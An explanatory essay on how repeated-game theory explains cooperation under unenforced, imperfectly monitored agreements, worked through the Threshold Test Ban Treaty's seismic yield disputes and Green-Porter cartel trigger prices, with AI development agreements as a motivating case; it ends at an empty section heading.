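# Sustaining cooperation under imperfect monitoring without a common enforcer: repeated games, treaties and AI safety agreements

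## Agreements that nobody enforces and nobody can fully observe

States, and sometimes rival firms, make agreements that no higher authority can compel them to keep. Such an agreement lasts only if each party expects to lose more later by cheating than it would gain now. The theory of repeated games, a branch of economics, studies parties who face the same choice repeatedly and can react to the past, and it gives conditions under which such agreements can last. These conditions are harder to meet when no party sees exactly what the others do, which is normal in arms control and would also be true under any agreement to limit or slow the development of artificial intelligence. A breach of an AI agreement might also bring a lasting advantage before anyone could respond.

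### A cap on nuclear tests

On 3 July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited American and Soviet underground weapon tests to an explosive yield of 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Either side could gain by secretly exceeding the cap. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wrote in *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) that the Soviet Union's main motives for doing so would be to test weapons at full yield or to hide exotic weapons programmes. No court could compel either government to comply, and the US Senate did not consent to ratification until September 1990. Both governments nevertheless said that they were observing the cap, and they continued testing under it. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) count about 220 American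 explosions and 278 Soviet ones in fourteen years.

Neither side could measure the other's yields directly. American analysts estimated Soviet yields from the size of seismic waves recorded outside the Soviet Union, using a formula fitted to explosions of known yield. In 1974 they thought the method accurate to within a "factor of two", meaning that for a true yield of 150 kilotons, 95 per cent of estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly either, so the negotiators allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, a provision nicknamed the "whoops clause".

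### The game played once, and repeated

The standard model of this situation is the prisoner's dilemma. Two parties, A and B, each choose whether to comply or breach, without knowing what the other will choose. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

| | B complies | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A breaches** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The victim's payoff could be any number below 0. If B complies, A gets 3 by breaching and 2 by complying. If B breaches, A gets 0 by breaching and −1 by complying. So whatever B does, A does better by breaching, and the same holds for B. If the game is played once, both breach and get 0 each, though they would each have got 2 if both had complied.

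The analysis below relies mainly on two quantities from this table. The gain from cooperation, c, is how much more a party gets per period when all comply than when all breach, which is 2 here. The gain from cheating, g, is how much a party adds to its payoff in one period by breaching while the other complies, which is 3 − 2 = 1 here.

Some rivalries have different payoffs. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to build superintelligent AI would be a "trust dilemma", in which each state prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome and races only if it believes the other will. The payoff for cheating alone would then fall from 3 to below the 2 for mutual restraint. Each state would still want to see what the other was doing.

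Now let the same two parties meet period after period, with no known last period, and let each see exactly what the other did. Each weighs the next period's payoff by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff two periods off counts for δ², and so on. Both adopt the same plan: comply until somebody breaches, then breach for ever. A party that always complies gets

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

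A party that cheats gets 3 at once and 0 in every period after that. Complying is at least as good when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which means δ ≥ 1/3. With letters in place of the numbers, the condition c/(1 − δ) ≥ c + g rearranges to

δ ≥ g/(c + g).

The threat is believable because a party that kept complying while the other breached would get −1 instead of 0. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, credit the general form of this argument to the economist James Friedman. Below the threshold, no harsher threat could keep both parties complying in every period, because a party can always secure 0 by breaching.

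A "period" here is the time one party needs to find out what the other did and react, so slow discovery has the same effect as impatience. If a government discounts the future by 10 per cent a year and the other side would catch it cheating within a year, its δ is 0.9. If discovery took ten years, its δ would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, just above the threshold of one third.

A known end date makes cooperation even harder to sustain. In the last period neither side has future cooperation to lose, so both breach. Expecting this, both also breach in the period before, and so on back to the first. Fudenberg and Maskin add that experiments and anecdotes suggest people often cooperate in long finite games anyway. One explanation they discuss is that a small doubt about the other side's motives is enough to make a reputation worth keeping.

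The test cap fits the model only loosely, because g was probably small. According to van der Vink and Paine, Washington most likely chose 150 kilotons because the limit hardly disturbed its own weapons programme. Both sides also had almost two years to test bigger designs before the cap took effect. When g is that small, compliance takes little patience, so the case is weak evidence that fear of retaliation held either side back. It is much better evidence about what happens when the signals are doubtful.

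### What the folk theorem promises

The reasoning that supports steady compliance supports a great many other arrangements too. Economists call the general result the folk theorem. In plain words: if the parties are patient enough, any pattern of behaviour can last so long as it gives each party more, on average, than the least to which the others could hold it. Rasmusen (1992) puts it more briefly, as the claim that an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes. (An equilibrium is a set of plans from which no party gains by departing alone.)

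In the example the floor is 0, and several arrangements give both sides more than that. If both always comply, each averages 2. If both comply only every other period, each averages 1. If B tolerates A exceeding the cap every fourth period, A averages 2.25 and B averages 1.25. Mutual breach in every period is also an equilibrium, and it requires no patience because neither side gains by complying alone.

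The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible but gives no reason to expect it. Two governments stuck in mutual breach may be just as rational as two that comply. The theorem does not explain what moves governments from breach to compliance, such as a negotiation or a text that defines what counts as a breach.

Much of the mathematical difficulty lies in giving punishers a reason to impose penalties, which usually hurt them too. For two parties, Fudenberg and Maskin have each side hold down the other's payoff for a set number of periods, after which both return to the original arrangement. With more parties, their proof relies on rewarding those who carried out the punishment. Manea (2016) notes in *Repeated Games* that this is impossible if the punisher and the offender have identical payoffs, because any reward for one would also reward the other.

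A short penalty can be enough to deter cheating. In the example, if both parties breach for one period after someone cheats and then return to compliance, the cheater gains 1 from cheating but loses 2δ from the penalty. This deters any party with a δ of at least one half. The short penalty requires more patience than the permanent threat, but the parties lose far less if someone triggers it by mistake.

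### False alarms and missed breaches

Mistakes are unavoidable when the parties see signals instead of each other's actions. A signal is an observation that depends on what a party did but doesn't reveal it with certainty, such as a seismic estimate of a nuclear test's yield. The false alarm rate, p, is the chance of a bad signal in a period when everyone complied. The detection rate, q, is the chance of a bad signal in a period when one party cheated, so a breach goes unnoticed with probability 1 − q.

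The test cap shows the trade-off between false accusations and missed violations. Suppose the factor-of-two method has no bias and Moscow tests at exactly 150 kilotons. If Washington counts every estimate above 150 as a bad signal, it will accuse an honest tester half the time, because half of the estimates land above the true value. It will also catch a 300-kiloton test about 39 times in 40. If Washington instead waits for an estimate above 300, it will accuse the honest tester only once in 40 times but miss half of all 300-kiloton tests. Better measurement reduces both errors. Van der Vink and Paine calculate that combining three independent methods of equal quality would have cut the factor from 2 to 1.5.

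In practice the method exaggerated Soviet yields, because its formula was fitted to the Nevada test site, where hot rock weakens seismic waves. The rock under the Soviet sites does not weaken them in this way. American scientists had a warning as early as 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska. After the cap took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre reported Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the claims. In 1977 the centre's reviewers accepted that the formula needed a correction, but they recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) puts the right correction for the main Soviet site at about 0.45 units of seismic magnitude, against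 the official 0.2. On Evernden and Marsh's formula, that shortfall roughly doubles the estimate, so a test at the limit would be measured at about 300 kilotons. From 1981 to 1990 the US executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

The accusers thought the correction was itself a way of excusing violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had introduced assumptions that made apparent 300-kiloton violations count as compliant tests. The Alaskan explosion is strong evidence against this, because the Americans knew its yield and the uncorrected formula overstated it almost fourfold. But nobody could establish that the Soviets had fully complied. In 1990 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence ruled out any major violation and found the pattern consistent with either full compliance or a few slight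 breaches.

American tests raised the same problem. In 1988 Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch the Americans demonstrate their preferred on-site instrument on a US test. It measured the explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the cap, but US officials declared the test compliant. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured it at 140 kilotons.

A party can tolerate some missed breaches. The Nixon and Ford administrations judged that sustained testing above the cap would show up in the record, and that a single undetected test would bring little military advantage. False alarms are a bigger problem for the theory, because they can trigger the threatened penalty when everyone has complied. Suppose the parties still plan to breach permanently, but now do so at the first bad signal, and suppose p, the chance of such a signal in any period when everyone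 complies, is one in 20. Even if nobody ever cheats, the agreement has only about a 36 per cent chance of surviving twenty periods. The parties cannot solve this by reliably overlooking bad signals when they are confident that everyone complied, because a cheat could then count on the same indulgence and the threat would deter nobody. Under imperfect observation, the parties must therefore sometimes carry out a penalty when nobody has cheated, though they can choose how often and how severely.

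### Who sees the signal

It also matters whether the parties see the same thing. Under public monitoring, they all observe the same signal. It may be misleading, but everyone knows when it was bad and therefore when the penalty is due. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) proved in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* that the folk theorem still holds in this setting if, among other conditions, the signal lets the parties statistically distinguish one side's cheating from another's. The equilibria constructed in this literature often depend on the players knowing the signal's probabilities exactly, which *Folk Theorems, Second Version* describes as somewhat unrealistic. In the 1980s, the size of the seismic bias was in dispute, and so was the false alarm rate that depended on it.

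Cooperation is harder to sustain under private monitoring, where each party has its own signal and does not know what the others saw. If one party starts a penalty after a bad private signal, a rival who saw nothing wrong may take the penalty for the first breach. The test cap began close to this condition, because Moscow knew its own yields while Washington estimated them with a formula whose constants it kept secret. Communication can help. In *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Laclau (2012) lets players communicate freely and recovers a folk theorem for some networks of players who do not see each other's actions.

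Parties that see the same signal can still disagree about what it shows. On 22 June 2020 a station in Kazakhstan belonging to the global test-ban monitoring network recorded a tremor of magnitude 2.75 from the direction of Lop Nur, China's test site. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said it was almost certainly an explosion and looked like a nuclear test, which China denies. In NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), a Norwegian verification expert said that the signal was weak, that only one station had recorded it, and that nobody could confirm or rule out a test. The network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT and above, and its director said the recorded events were far smaller, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. The public evidence does not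 settle whether this was a breach that monitoring nearly missed or a false alarm.

### From signal to response

To survive doubts of this kind, an agreement needs a five-step procedure between the signal and the penalty.

The parties **monitor** so that a cheat runs a real risk of discovery. Monitoring includes improving the instruments. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026) reports that the United States set off a chemical explosion underground on 30 September 2026 to improve its detection of small nuclear blasts.

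They **complain** to tell the other party what they privately suspect, so that it can explain itself or stop. Washington has reportedly been doing this with Beijing in confidential talks (Political Wire, *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests*, 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal).

They **review** the evidence to separate false alarms from breaches before anyone pays for them.

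They **penalise** so that a party which weighs up cheating expects to lose more than g.

They also **restore** compliance, because c is lost for as long as a penalty lasts, and some of those penalized will have done nothing wrong.

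## Checking whether an agreement can hold

Such a procedure is worth having only if some penalty could deter the parties from cheating. Whether one could depends on five quantities: the gain from cooperation c, the gain from cheating g, the discount factor δ, the false alarm rate p and the detection rate q. The test below assumes that all parties see the same signal, either good or bad, after each period.

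### The deterrence test

The plan to be tested comes from Edward Green and Robert Porter's 1984 model of cartels, which *Repeated Games II* (Levin, 2006) summarises. The firms choose their output privately and see only the market price, which also moves with demand. They restrict output until the price falls below a stated level, compete normally for T periods, and then restrict output again.

Two parties to a treaty could do the same. Both comply until a bad signal appears. Then both breach for T periods, with a payoff of 0 in each period, and resume compliance regardless of the signals during those periods.

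Let W be what the agreement is worth to one party at the start of a period of compliance, counting that period and the whole discounted future. The party gets c now. With probability 1 − p the signal is good, and the next period starts from the same position. With probability p the signal is bad, and the party returns to that position only after T periods of nothing. So

W = c + δ(1 − p)W + δp·δᵀW,

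which gives W = c/(1 − δ + pδ(1 − δᵀ)). Multiplying by 1 − δ turns this total into an average per period:

V = c(1 − δ)/(1 − δ + pδ(1 − δᵀ)).

A party that cheats once gains g and raises the chance of a penalty from p to q. The penalty delays the party's return to W by T periods, which costs it δ(1 − δᵀ)W. The threat therefore deters cheating if g ≤ (q − p)δ(1 − δᵀ)W, or, in per-period terms,

g(1 − δ) ≤ (q − p)δ(1 − δᵀ)V.

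Checking a single breach is enough, because in games of this kind a longer series of breaches cannot benefit a party if no single breach does. Complying alone during the penalty doesn't benefit a party either, since it would not end the penalty sooner. With perfect monitoring (p = 0, q = 1) and a permanent penalty, the inequality reduces to δ ≥ g/(c + g), the condition for the game without noise.

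The same test is easier to use when written in terms of S = δ + δ² + … + δᵀ, the length of the penalty with later periods discounted. Then V = c/(1 + pS), and the condition becomes g ≤ (q − p)SV.

### When no penalty is long enough

A longer penalty raises S, so a cheat loses more periods of cooperation. It also lowers V, because honest parties spend more time in penalties that false alarms set off, and a less valuable agreement is a weaker thing to threaten someone with. Putting the expression for V into the condition shows which effect wins:

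S × ((q − p)c − pg) ≥ g.

If the bracket is zero or negative, no value of S satisfies this. The bracket is positive only when

q/p > 1 + g/c.

The ratio q/p measures how much more likely a bad signal is after a breach than after honest behaviour. If the ratio is too low, a longer penalty does not help, and neither does more patience, because δ does not appear in the condition. The parties then need either a smaller g relative to c or a better signal, which may mean changing the threshold for raising an alarm.

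### The price of noise

Suppose the penalty is just long enough, so that g = (q − p)SV exactly. Since V(1 + pS) = c, the agreement is worth V = c − pSV, and SV equals g/(q − p). So

V = c − gp/(q − p).

The term gp/(q − p) is the average amount each party loses per period to undeserved penalties caused by noise. A longer penalty would lower V further, so this value of V is the most the plan can deliver. Patience does not reduce the loss, since δ does not appear in this term either.

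The table works three cases with c = 2, g = 1 and δ = 0.9. The ratio q/p must then exceed 1.5.

| p | q | q/p | S needed | Shortest penalty that works | V | Ceiling c − gp/(q − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.18 | 2 periods | 1.84 | 1.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 periods | 1.24 | 1.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | no value works | none | – | 0 |

With p = 0.05 and q = 0.5, the bracket is 0.45 × 2 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.85, so S must be at least 1/0.85, or 1.18. One period of penalty gives S = 0.9, which is too little. Two periods give S = 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, which is enough, and V is then 2/(1 + 0.05 × 1.71) = 1.84. A permanent penalty (S = 9) would also deter cheating here, but it would cut V to 1.38.

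With p = 0.2 and q = 0.5, the bracket falls to 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and S must reach 2.5. Three periods of mutual breach give 2.44, which is slightly too low. Four give 3.10, and V is 2/(1 + 0.2 × 3.10) = 1.24. Both parties are honest, but a false alarm occurs on average once every five periods of compliance and triggers four periods of mutual breach, so in the long run they spend four periods in nine in breach.

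With p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, the bracket is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. The monitor carries some information, since a breach makes a bad signal 1.5 times as likely, but not enough to sustain the agreement. A slightly better monitor would not be enough at δ = 0.9 either. S cannot exceed 9, so the bracket must be at least 1/9, which requires a detection rate of about 0.36.

More patience helps only a little. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.5, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 shortens the necessary penalty from four periods to three and raises V from 1.24 to 1.26. V stays below 1.33 because penalties come in whole periods, and the parties could close the gap with a lottery. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, let players condition on a random draw that everyone can see, so that a penalty can follow with a probability below one. At δ = 0.9, V would be exactly 1.33 if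 the four-period penalty followed about 81 per cent of bad signals. But the gain is small, and two governments seem unlikely to draw lots over a treaty violation.

The loss from false alarms does not depend on fixing the length of the penalty in advance. Levin works through a version with c = 1 and g = 1 in which the penalty lasts until the first good signal. With a false alarm rate of 0.1, a detection rate of 0.5 and a 0.85 chance of a bad signal when both breach, his formulas give a best value of 0.75, the same as 1 − 0.1/0.4. But this version works only for discount factors between about 0.87 and 0.91. A more patient party would comply during the penalty in the hope of producing the good signal that ends it.

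### Moving benefits instead of destroying them

Noise lowers the parties' total payoff because the penalty hurts everyone. When an alarm sounds, both parties lose T periods of cooperation, and nobody gains what they lose. The 1994 theorem of Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin shows that patient parties can avoid nearly all of this loss if signals indicate who probably cheated. They respond to a bad signal by shifting future benefits from the suspect to the others.

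Suppose a separate instrument monitors each party, with p = 0.2 and q = 0.5 for each, and the parties can transfer benefits to each other one for one, for instance by adjusting shares of a joint quota. When the signal about A is bad, A forfeits future benefits worth L to B. Cheating raises A's expected forfeit by (q − p)L, so deterring it requires L to be at least g/(q − p), or 3.33. At that level, an honest A expects to forfeit 0.2 × 3.33 = 0.67 per period to false alarms and to receive 0.67 from false alarms about B, so each party keeps the full 2 on average. With a shared penalty, each party would lose the 0.67 with no offsetting gain.

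Nobody can force A to hand anything over, so A must still prefer its reduced share to leaving the agreement. Whether it does depends partly on how patient it is. At δ = 0.9, the agreement is worth a total of 20 to each party (2/0.1), so one forfeit takes about a sixth of that, and a run of false alarms could leave A with too little reason to stay. At δ = 0.99, the total is 200, and the same forfeit takes only about a sixtieth.

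The theorem covers the same average payoffs as the ordinary folk theorem, except those at the edge of what the parties could jointly produce. It also requires that the parties' payoffs can vary independently, since otherwise no party could lose without the others losing too. Exact efficiency generally still can't be achieved. Levin explains that a party that must get the best possible payoff in every future period gets it even after bad signals, so cheating wouldn't lower its future payoffs.

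The forfeits also give B a reason to produce bad signals about A, because B gains from each one. The example leaves this out, so its calculation holds only if B cannot influence the signals.

### When two parties' breaches look alike

The signals must meet two requirements, together known as identifiability. Each party's different actions must produce different patterns of signals, so that its cheating is statistically visible. And for any two parties, A and B, there must be some way of behaving from which a change by A shifts the odds of the signals differently from any change by B. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016), which applies the theorem to firms that promise to tell each other about security problems, calls this second requirement pairwise full rank and states it in terms of a matrix. The matrix has one row for each action open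 to A and one for each action open to B, and each row lists the probability of every possible signal under that action. Its rank must equal the number of rows minus one.

This requirement rules out a common design, the single yes-or-no alarm. If A and B each choose between complying and breaching, the matrix has four rows and needs rank three. An alarm with only two readings gives the matrix two columns, so its rank cannot exceed two. The parties need at least three possible readings, such as "nothing unusual", "A looks suspicious" and "B looks suspicious".

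Suppose two states of similar size agree to cap emissions of a gas that mixes quickly through the atmosphere, and the only evidence of compliance is the gas's global concentration. A breach by either state raises the concentration by the same amount. Even a very precise measurement therefore shows only that somebody probably cheated, and gives no reason to take benefits from one state more than from the other. Seismic monitoring of nuclear tests is much better at identifying which state is responsible. Its estimates of yield were poor, but it could distinguish a test at a Soviet site from one in Nevada.

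*An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) shows how much imperfect monitoring can reduce the gains from cooperation. Two partners choose their efforts in secret, and each sees only whether their joint project succeeds or fails. The probability of success is the sum of their efforts. In one version, each partner's payoff is 1 for success or 0 for failure, minus 2.8a², where a is that partner's effort. If they play once, each chooses an effort of about 0.18 and expects a payoff of 0.27. If both chose 0.36, each would expect 0.36. When the game is repeated, their average payoff cannot exceed 0.30, however patient they are, provided they discount the future at all.

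Sufficiently patient partners can reach 0.30 by each putting in 0.5, which is more than is efficient but makes the project certain to succeed. There are then no false alarms, because a failure proves that somebody shirked, and both drop back to low effort for good. A treaty party could do something similar by staying so far inside a limit that honest behaviour never looks like a violation, but it would give up whatever the unused margin was worth.

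Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin trace the loss in the cartel models to an assumption that all firms follow identical plans. If the plans can differ, the loss disappears as the firms become very patient, even though one firm's extra output depresses the price just as much as another's. The firms' breaches have to be distinguishable only at some pattern of behaviour, and treating the firms differently can make them so.

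The requirement also matters less if only one side is hard to observe. Radner and colleagues point out that a party under imperfect monitoring needs rewards after good signals as well as penalties after bad ones. If both parties are hard to observe and one signal covers both, they are due rewards at the same time, and there is nothing left over to reward them with. If only A is hard to observe, B can provide A's rewards and receive A's penalties.

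### How much patience the theorem needs

The 1994 theorem holds the quality of monitoring fixed and promises that enough patience exists. It gives no figure, and a designer with a given monitor and given governments needs one. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, supply a limit that applies to every possible plan, whether the signals are public or private:

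gain from deviating ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs ).

Detectability measures how far a breach shifts the odds of the signals. For a single good-or-bad signal it equals (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a bad signal if a party complies and q is the probability if it breaches. The denominator is the signal's variance, which matters because rewards and penalties deter breaches only if payoffs change with the signals. Roughly, cooperation is impossible if detectability is much smaller than 1 − δ, where δ is the discount factor. It is possible if detectability is much larger, provided that the signals are public, each party's conduct produces its own independent signal, and no signal is too rare.

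Detectability is about 4.3, 0.56 and 0.06 for the three cases in the table, and 1 − δ is 0.1. The most accurate monitor clearly passes this comparison. The comparison doesn't settle the case with the weakest monitor, because the rule applies only when one number is much larger than the other, and 0.06 and 0.1 are too close. The weakest monitor fails the deterrence test, but that test covers only shared penalties.

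Sugaya and Wolitzky's example shows how much shared and targeted responses can differ. Each party gets 1 from mutual compliance and 2 from cheating alone, and there is a separate signal of each party's action, which is correct with probability π. By their formula, when δ = 0.9 the average payoff is at most 0.99 if π is 0.8, and at most 0.87 if π is 0.6. When δ = 0.99, the limit for π = 0.6 rises to 0.99. These upper limits may not be achievable at a given δ, but by the 1994 theorem sufficiently patient parties can get as close to 1 as they like.

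A shared penalty does far worse with the same instruments. Since c and g are both 1, q/p must exceed 2. With π = 0.6, triggering the penalty only when both signals are bad makes p 0.16 and q 0.24, a ratio of 1.5. Triggering it when either signal is bad gives a ratio of only 1.19. Both ratios are below 2, so no shared penalty works, however patient the parties are.

Shared penalties also become harder to use as the number of parties grows. Suppose each party has its own instrument with a false alarm rate of 0.05 and a detection rate of 0.5, any alarm triggers a penalty for everyone, and c and g are still 2 and 1. With ten parties, the chance of at least one alarm is 40 per cent when all comply and 68 per cent when one cheats, which puts the ceiling on V at about 0.6. With twenty parties, the chances are 64 and 81 per cent. The ratio of the second chance to the first drops to 1.26, and no shared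 penalty of this kind can sustain cooperation. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky conclude more generally that shared responses like this sustain cooperation in large groups only under much stricter conditions than other responses do.

### What to estimate

Someone judging a proposed agreement would need estimates of the following.

| Quantity | What to ask | How well the parties usually know it |
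|---|---|---|
| c | What does each party gain per period if all comply? | Roughly; each knows its own gain better than the others' |
| g | What would one period of undetected cheating add? | Poorly for the other side, which has reason to understate it |
| δ | How long from a breach to a response, and how much do present leaders care about what follows? | The delay roughly, the leaders' patience poorly |
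| p | How often would honest behaviour look bad? | Moderately, if the instruments have known cases to calibrate on |
| q | How often would a real, concealed breach look bad? | Usually unknown |
| Identifiability | Do the signals show who probably cheated? | Usually well, from the design of the monitoring |
| Transferability | Can the parties shift benefits without destroying them? | Fairly well |
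| Number of parties | How many separate sources of false alarms are there? | Exactly |

The detection rate is the hardest of these to estimate. Unnoticed breaches go unrecorded, so the record cannot show what share of breaches the monitors caught. Staged trials help, but a real cheater would try to hide. The false alarm rate is easier to estimate because events whose true details are known can reveal a bias, as the Alaskan explosion of 1965 did for seismic estimates. But the accused party often knows that rate better than the accuser, as the Soviet Union did under the test cap.

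Small errors in estimating the monitor's accuracy matter when the monitor is mediocre. In the case with p = 0.2 and q = 0.5, a four-period penalty deters cheating. If the detection rate were actually 0.45, the parties would need five periods. If instead the false alarm rate were actually 0.25, they would need six, and V would drop from 1.24 to 0.97. The two-period penalty in the case with p = 0.05 tolerates larger errors. It deters cheating unless the detection rate falls below 0.37 or the false alarm rate rises above 0.138.

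In principle, the parties can sustain cooperation without knowing these rates. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010), in *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, prove a folk theorem for players who are unsure both of the payoffs and of how signals depend on actions. These players can do about as well as if they had known. But the theorem needs its own identifiability conditions and, like other folk theorems, applies to very patient players, so it is of little help to two governments with one instrument of uncertain reliability.

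The design of an agreement can partly protect against errors in estimating the discount factor δ. In the case with p = 0.2 and q = 0.5, the four-period penalty works for every discount factor above about 0.82, while the three-period penalty needs about 0.91. The longer penalty loses more cooperation after a false alarm but protects against having overestimated the other side's patience. This protection is harder to get with more elaborate plans. According to *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025), requiring a plan to be robust to the discount factor becomes relatively more restrictive as monitoring gets worse, because poor monitoring makes plans rely on random choices that are hard to enforce robustly. The less patient side also limits how much cooperation is possible. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin consider a long-lived player who meets a succession of opponents, each playing the prisoner's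 dilemma once. The opponents always cheat, so the long-lived player does too, however much it values the future.

When monitoring is free of noise, reacting faster has the same effect as being more patient. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) shows that this is no longer true when monitoring is imperfect. Greater patience, represented by a lower interest rate, still always helps cooperation. But when the interest rate is already low, shortening the time for which actions stay fixed, or reporting the accumulated evidence sooner, makes cooperation harder. When decisions are very frequent, each one rests on very little evidence, which is one reason to pool evidence over several periods before acting on it.

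Because several inputs are guesses, it makes sense to run the test on ranges. If p could lie between 0.1 and 0.2 and q between 0.3 and 0.5, then q/p lies between 1.5 and 5. With c = 2 and g = 1, the agreement holds comfortably when q/p is 5 but cannot hold when it is 1.5. Negotiators in that position would do better to improve the monitoring than to adjust the length of the penalty.

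## Choosing what to monitor and when to raise an alarm

The parties can often improve p and q without buying new instruments by changing which observation they rely on or how extreme it must be to count as a bad signal. The standard treatment of this choice comes from the economics of cartels, whose members cannot enforce their agreement in court.

### Price wars without cheating

Green and Porter (1984) devised the plan behind the deterrence test in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. Their plan is for firms that agree to restrict output but see only the market price, which also depends on demand.

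As an example, consider two firms with no production costs. Each period, the price is 12 minus their combined output, multiplied by a random demand factor that averages 1 and that neither firm can observe. If each firm produces 3, the price averages 6 and each earns 18 on average. If each chooses its most profitable output given the other's, both produce 4, the price averages 4 and each earns 16 on average, so c is 2. A firm that secretly produces 4.5 while the other keeps to 3 earns 20.25 on average, so g is 2.25.

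This cheating lowers the average price from 6 to 4.5. But the price is also 4.5 when both firms comply and demand is a quarter below normal, so a low price may result from either secret overproduction or a weak market. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Each produces 3 until the market price falls below the trigger, then 4 for a fixed number of periods, and then 3 again.

A firm that produces slightly more than its share earns more now but makes a price war slightly more likely. In Green and Porter's equilibrium, these two effects cancel out at the agreed output, so firms have no reason to exceed it and never do. Price wars still happen without any cheating, because weak demand sometimes pushes the price below the trigger. In their illustration, the chance of this is 2.5 per cent a week and a war lasts ten weeks, so the firms fight about one price war a year.

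Every firm in the model can work this out, so they all know that weak demand caused the low price. They still need to fight, because if they forgave low prices, overproducing would carry no extra risk, and each firm in the example would want to raise its output from 3 to 4.5.

Green and Porter argue that a working cartel regularly goes through sudden price falls and later recoveries, which economists had usually taken as signs that the cartel had broken down or that its members were fighting off a newcomer. They limit the claim to industries that are stable over time, where firms choose only their output and so cannot punish one suspect separately, and where all firms see the same price, which reflects their conduct imperfectly. They also assume that firms know each other's costs. Governments rarely know each other's incentives that well, so a treaty designed the same way would probably face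 some real breaches as well as false alarms.

The cartel can also choose how far its members must restrict output. Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, showed that when firms set the trigger price and the length of the price war optimally, they should generally produce more than the output that maximises their joint profit, and that noisier demand is never a reason to lower the output limit. If each firm in the example produces 3.5 instead of 3, c falls by a quarter, from 2 to 1.5, but the most a firm can gain by cheating, g, falls by three quarters, from 2.25 to 0.56. The minimum ratio q/p, which is 1 + g/c, therefore drops from about 2.1 to 1.4. The most profitable deviation is also smaller and so harder to detect, which offsets part of the advantage.

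### Where to set the trigger

Moving the trigger changes p and q together, so a designer must choose among the pairs of p and q on a single curve. The cap on nuclear tests provides an example. Suppose again that the seismic estimates are unbiased and accurate to within a factor of two, and that an honest tester explodes 150 kilotons and a cheat explodes 200. With one estimate per period, δ = 0.9 and the illustrative payoffs c = 2 and g = 1 from the earlier calculations, the agreement can hold only if q/p is greater than 1.5.

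| Alarm if the estimate exceeds | p | q | q/p | Shortest penalty that works | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 kilotons | 0.70 | 0.91 | 1.3 | none | – |
| 150 kilotons | 0.50 | 0.79 | 1.6 | none | – |
| 200 kilotons | 0.21 | 0.50 | 2.4 | 4 periods | 1.22 |
| 250 kilotons | 0.074 | 0.26 | 3.6 | 5 periods | 1.57 |
| 300 kilotons | 0.025 | 0.13 | 5.0 | 10 periods | 1.74 |
| 400 kilotons | 0.003 | 0.025 | 9.0 | none | – |

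A trigger at 125 kilotons detects nine in ten breaches but fails to deter them, because compliant tests set it off almost as often. At 150 kilotons, the ratio of the two alarm rates is just above the minimum, but at this discount factor even a permanent penalty would not deter a breach. At 400 kilotons, an alarm is strong evidence of cheating, but only one breach in 40 sets it off, so again no penalty is severe enough.

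Between these extremes, higher alarm thresholds do better. An alarm at 300 kilotons misses seven breaches out of eight, yet the agreement is worth much more than with an alarm at 200, which catches half. The penalty at 300 is longer, but honest parties seldom suffer it. The general reason, given in a passage by Pearce (1992) reproduced in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), is that punishing a wider set of bad signals more mildly usually loses efficiency because it separates good from bad behaviour less well.

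Patience therefore has a benefit that is absent when the trigger is fixed. At δ = 0.99 the parties could set the alarm at 400 kilotons with a penalty of 28 periods, which raises V to 1.87.

A strict trigger depends heavily on knowing how far off the instrument's readings are. According to Evernden and Marsh's figures, the official American formula of the 1980s overestimated Soviet yields by about a factor of two. With that bias, an alarm set at 300 kilotons would have performed like the 150-kiloton alarm in the table, where half of all honest tests set it off and no penalty deters a breach. A government unsure of its calibration should be reluctant to attach a ten-period penalty to a single reading.

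### The railway cartel of the 1880s

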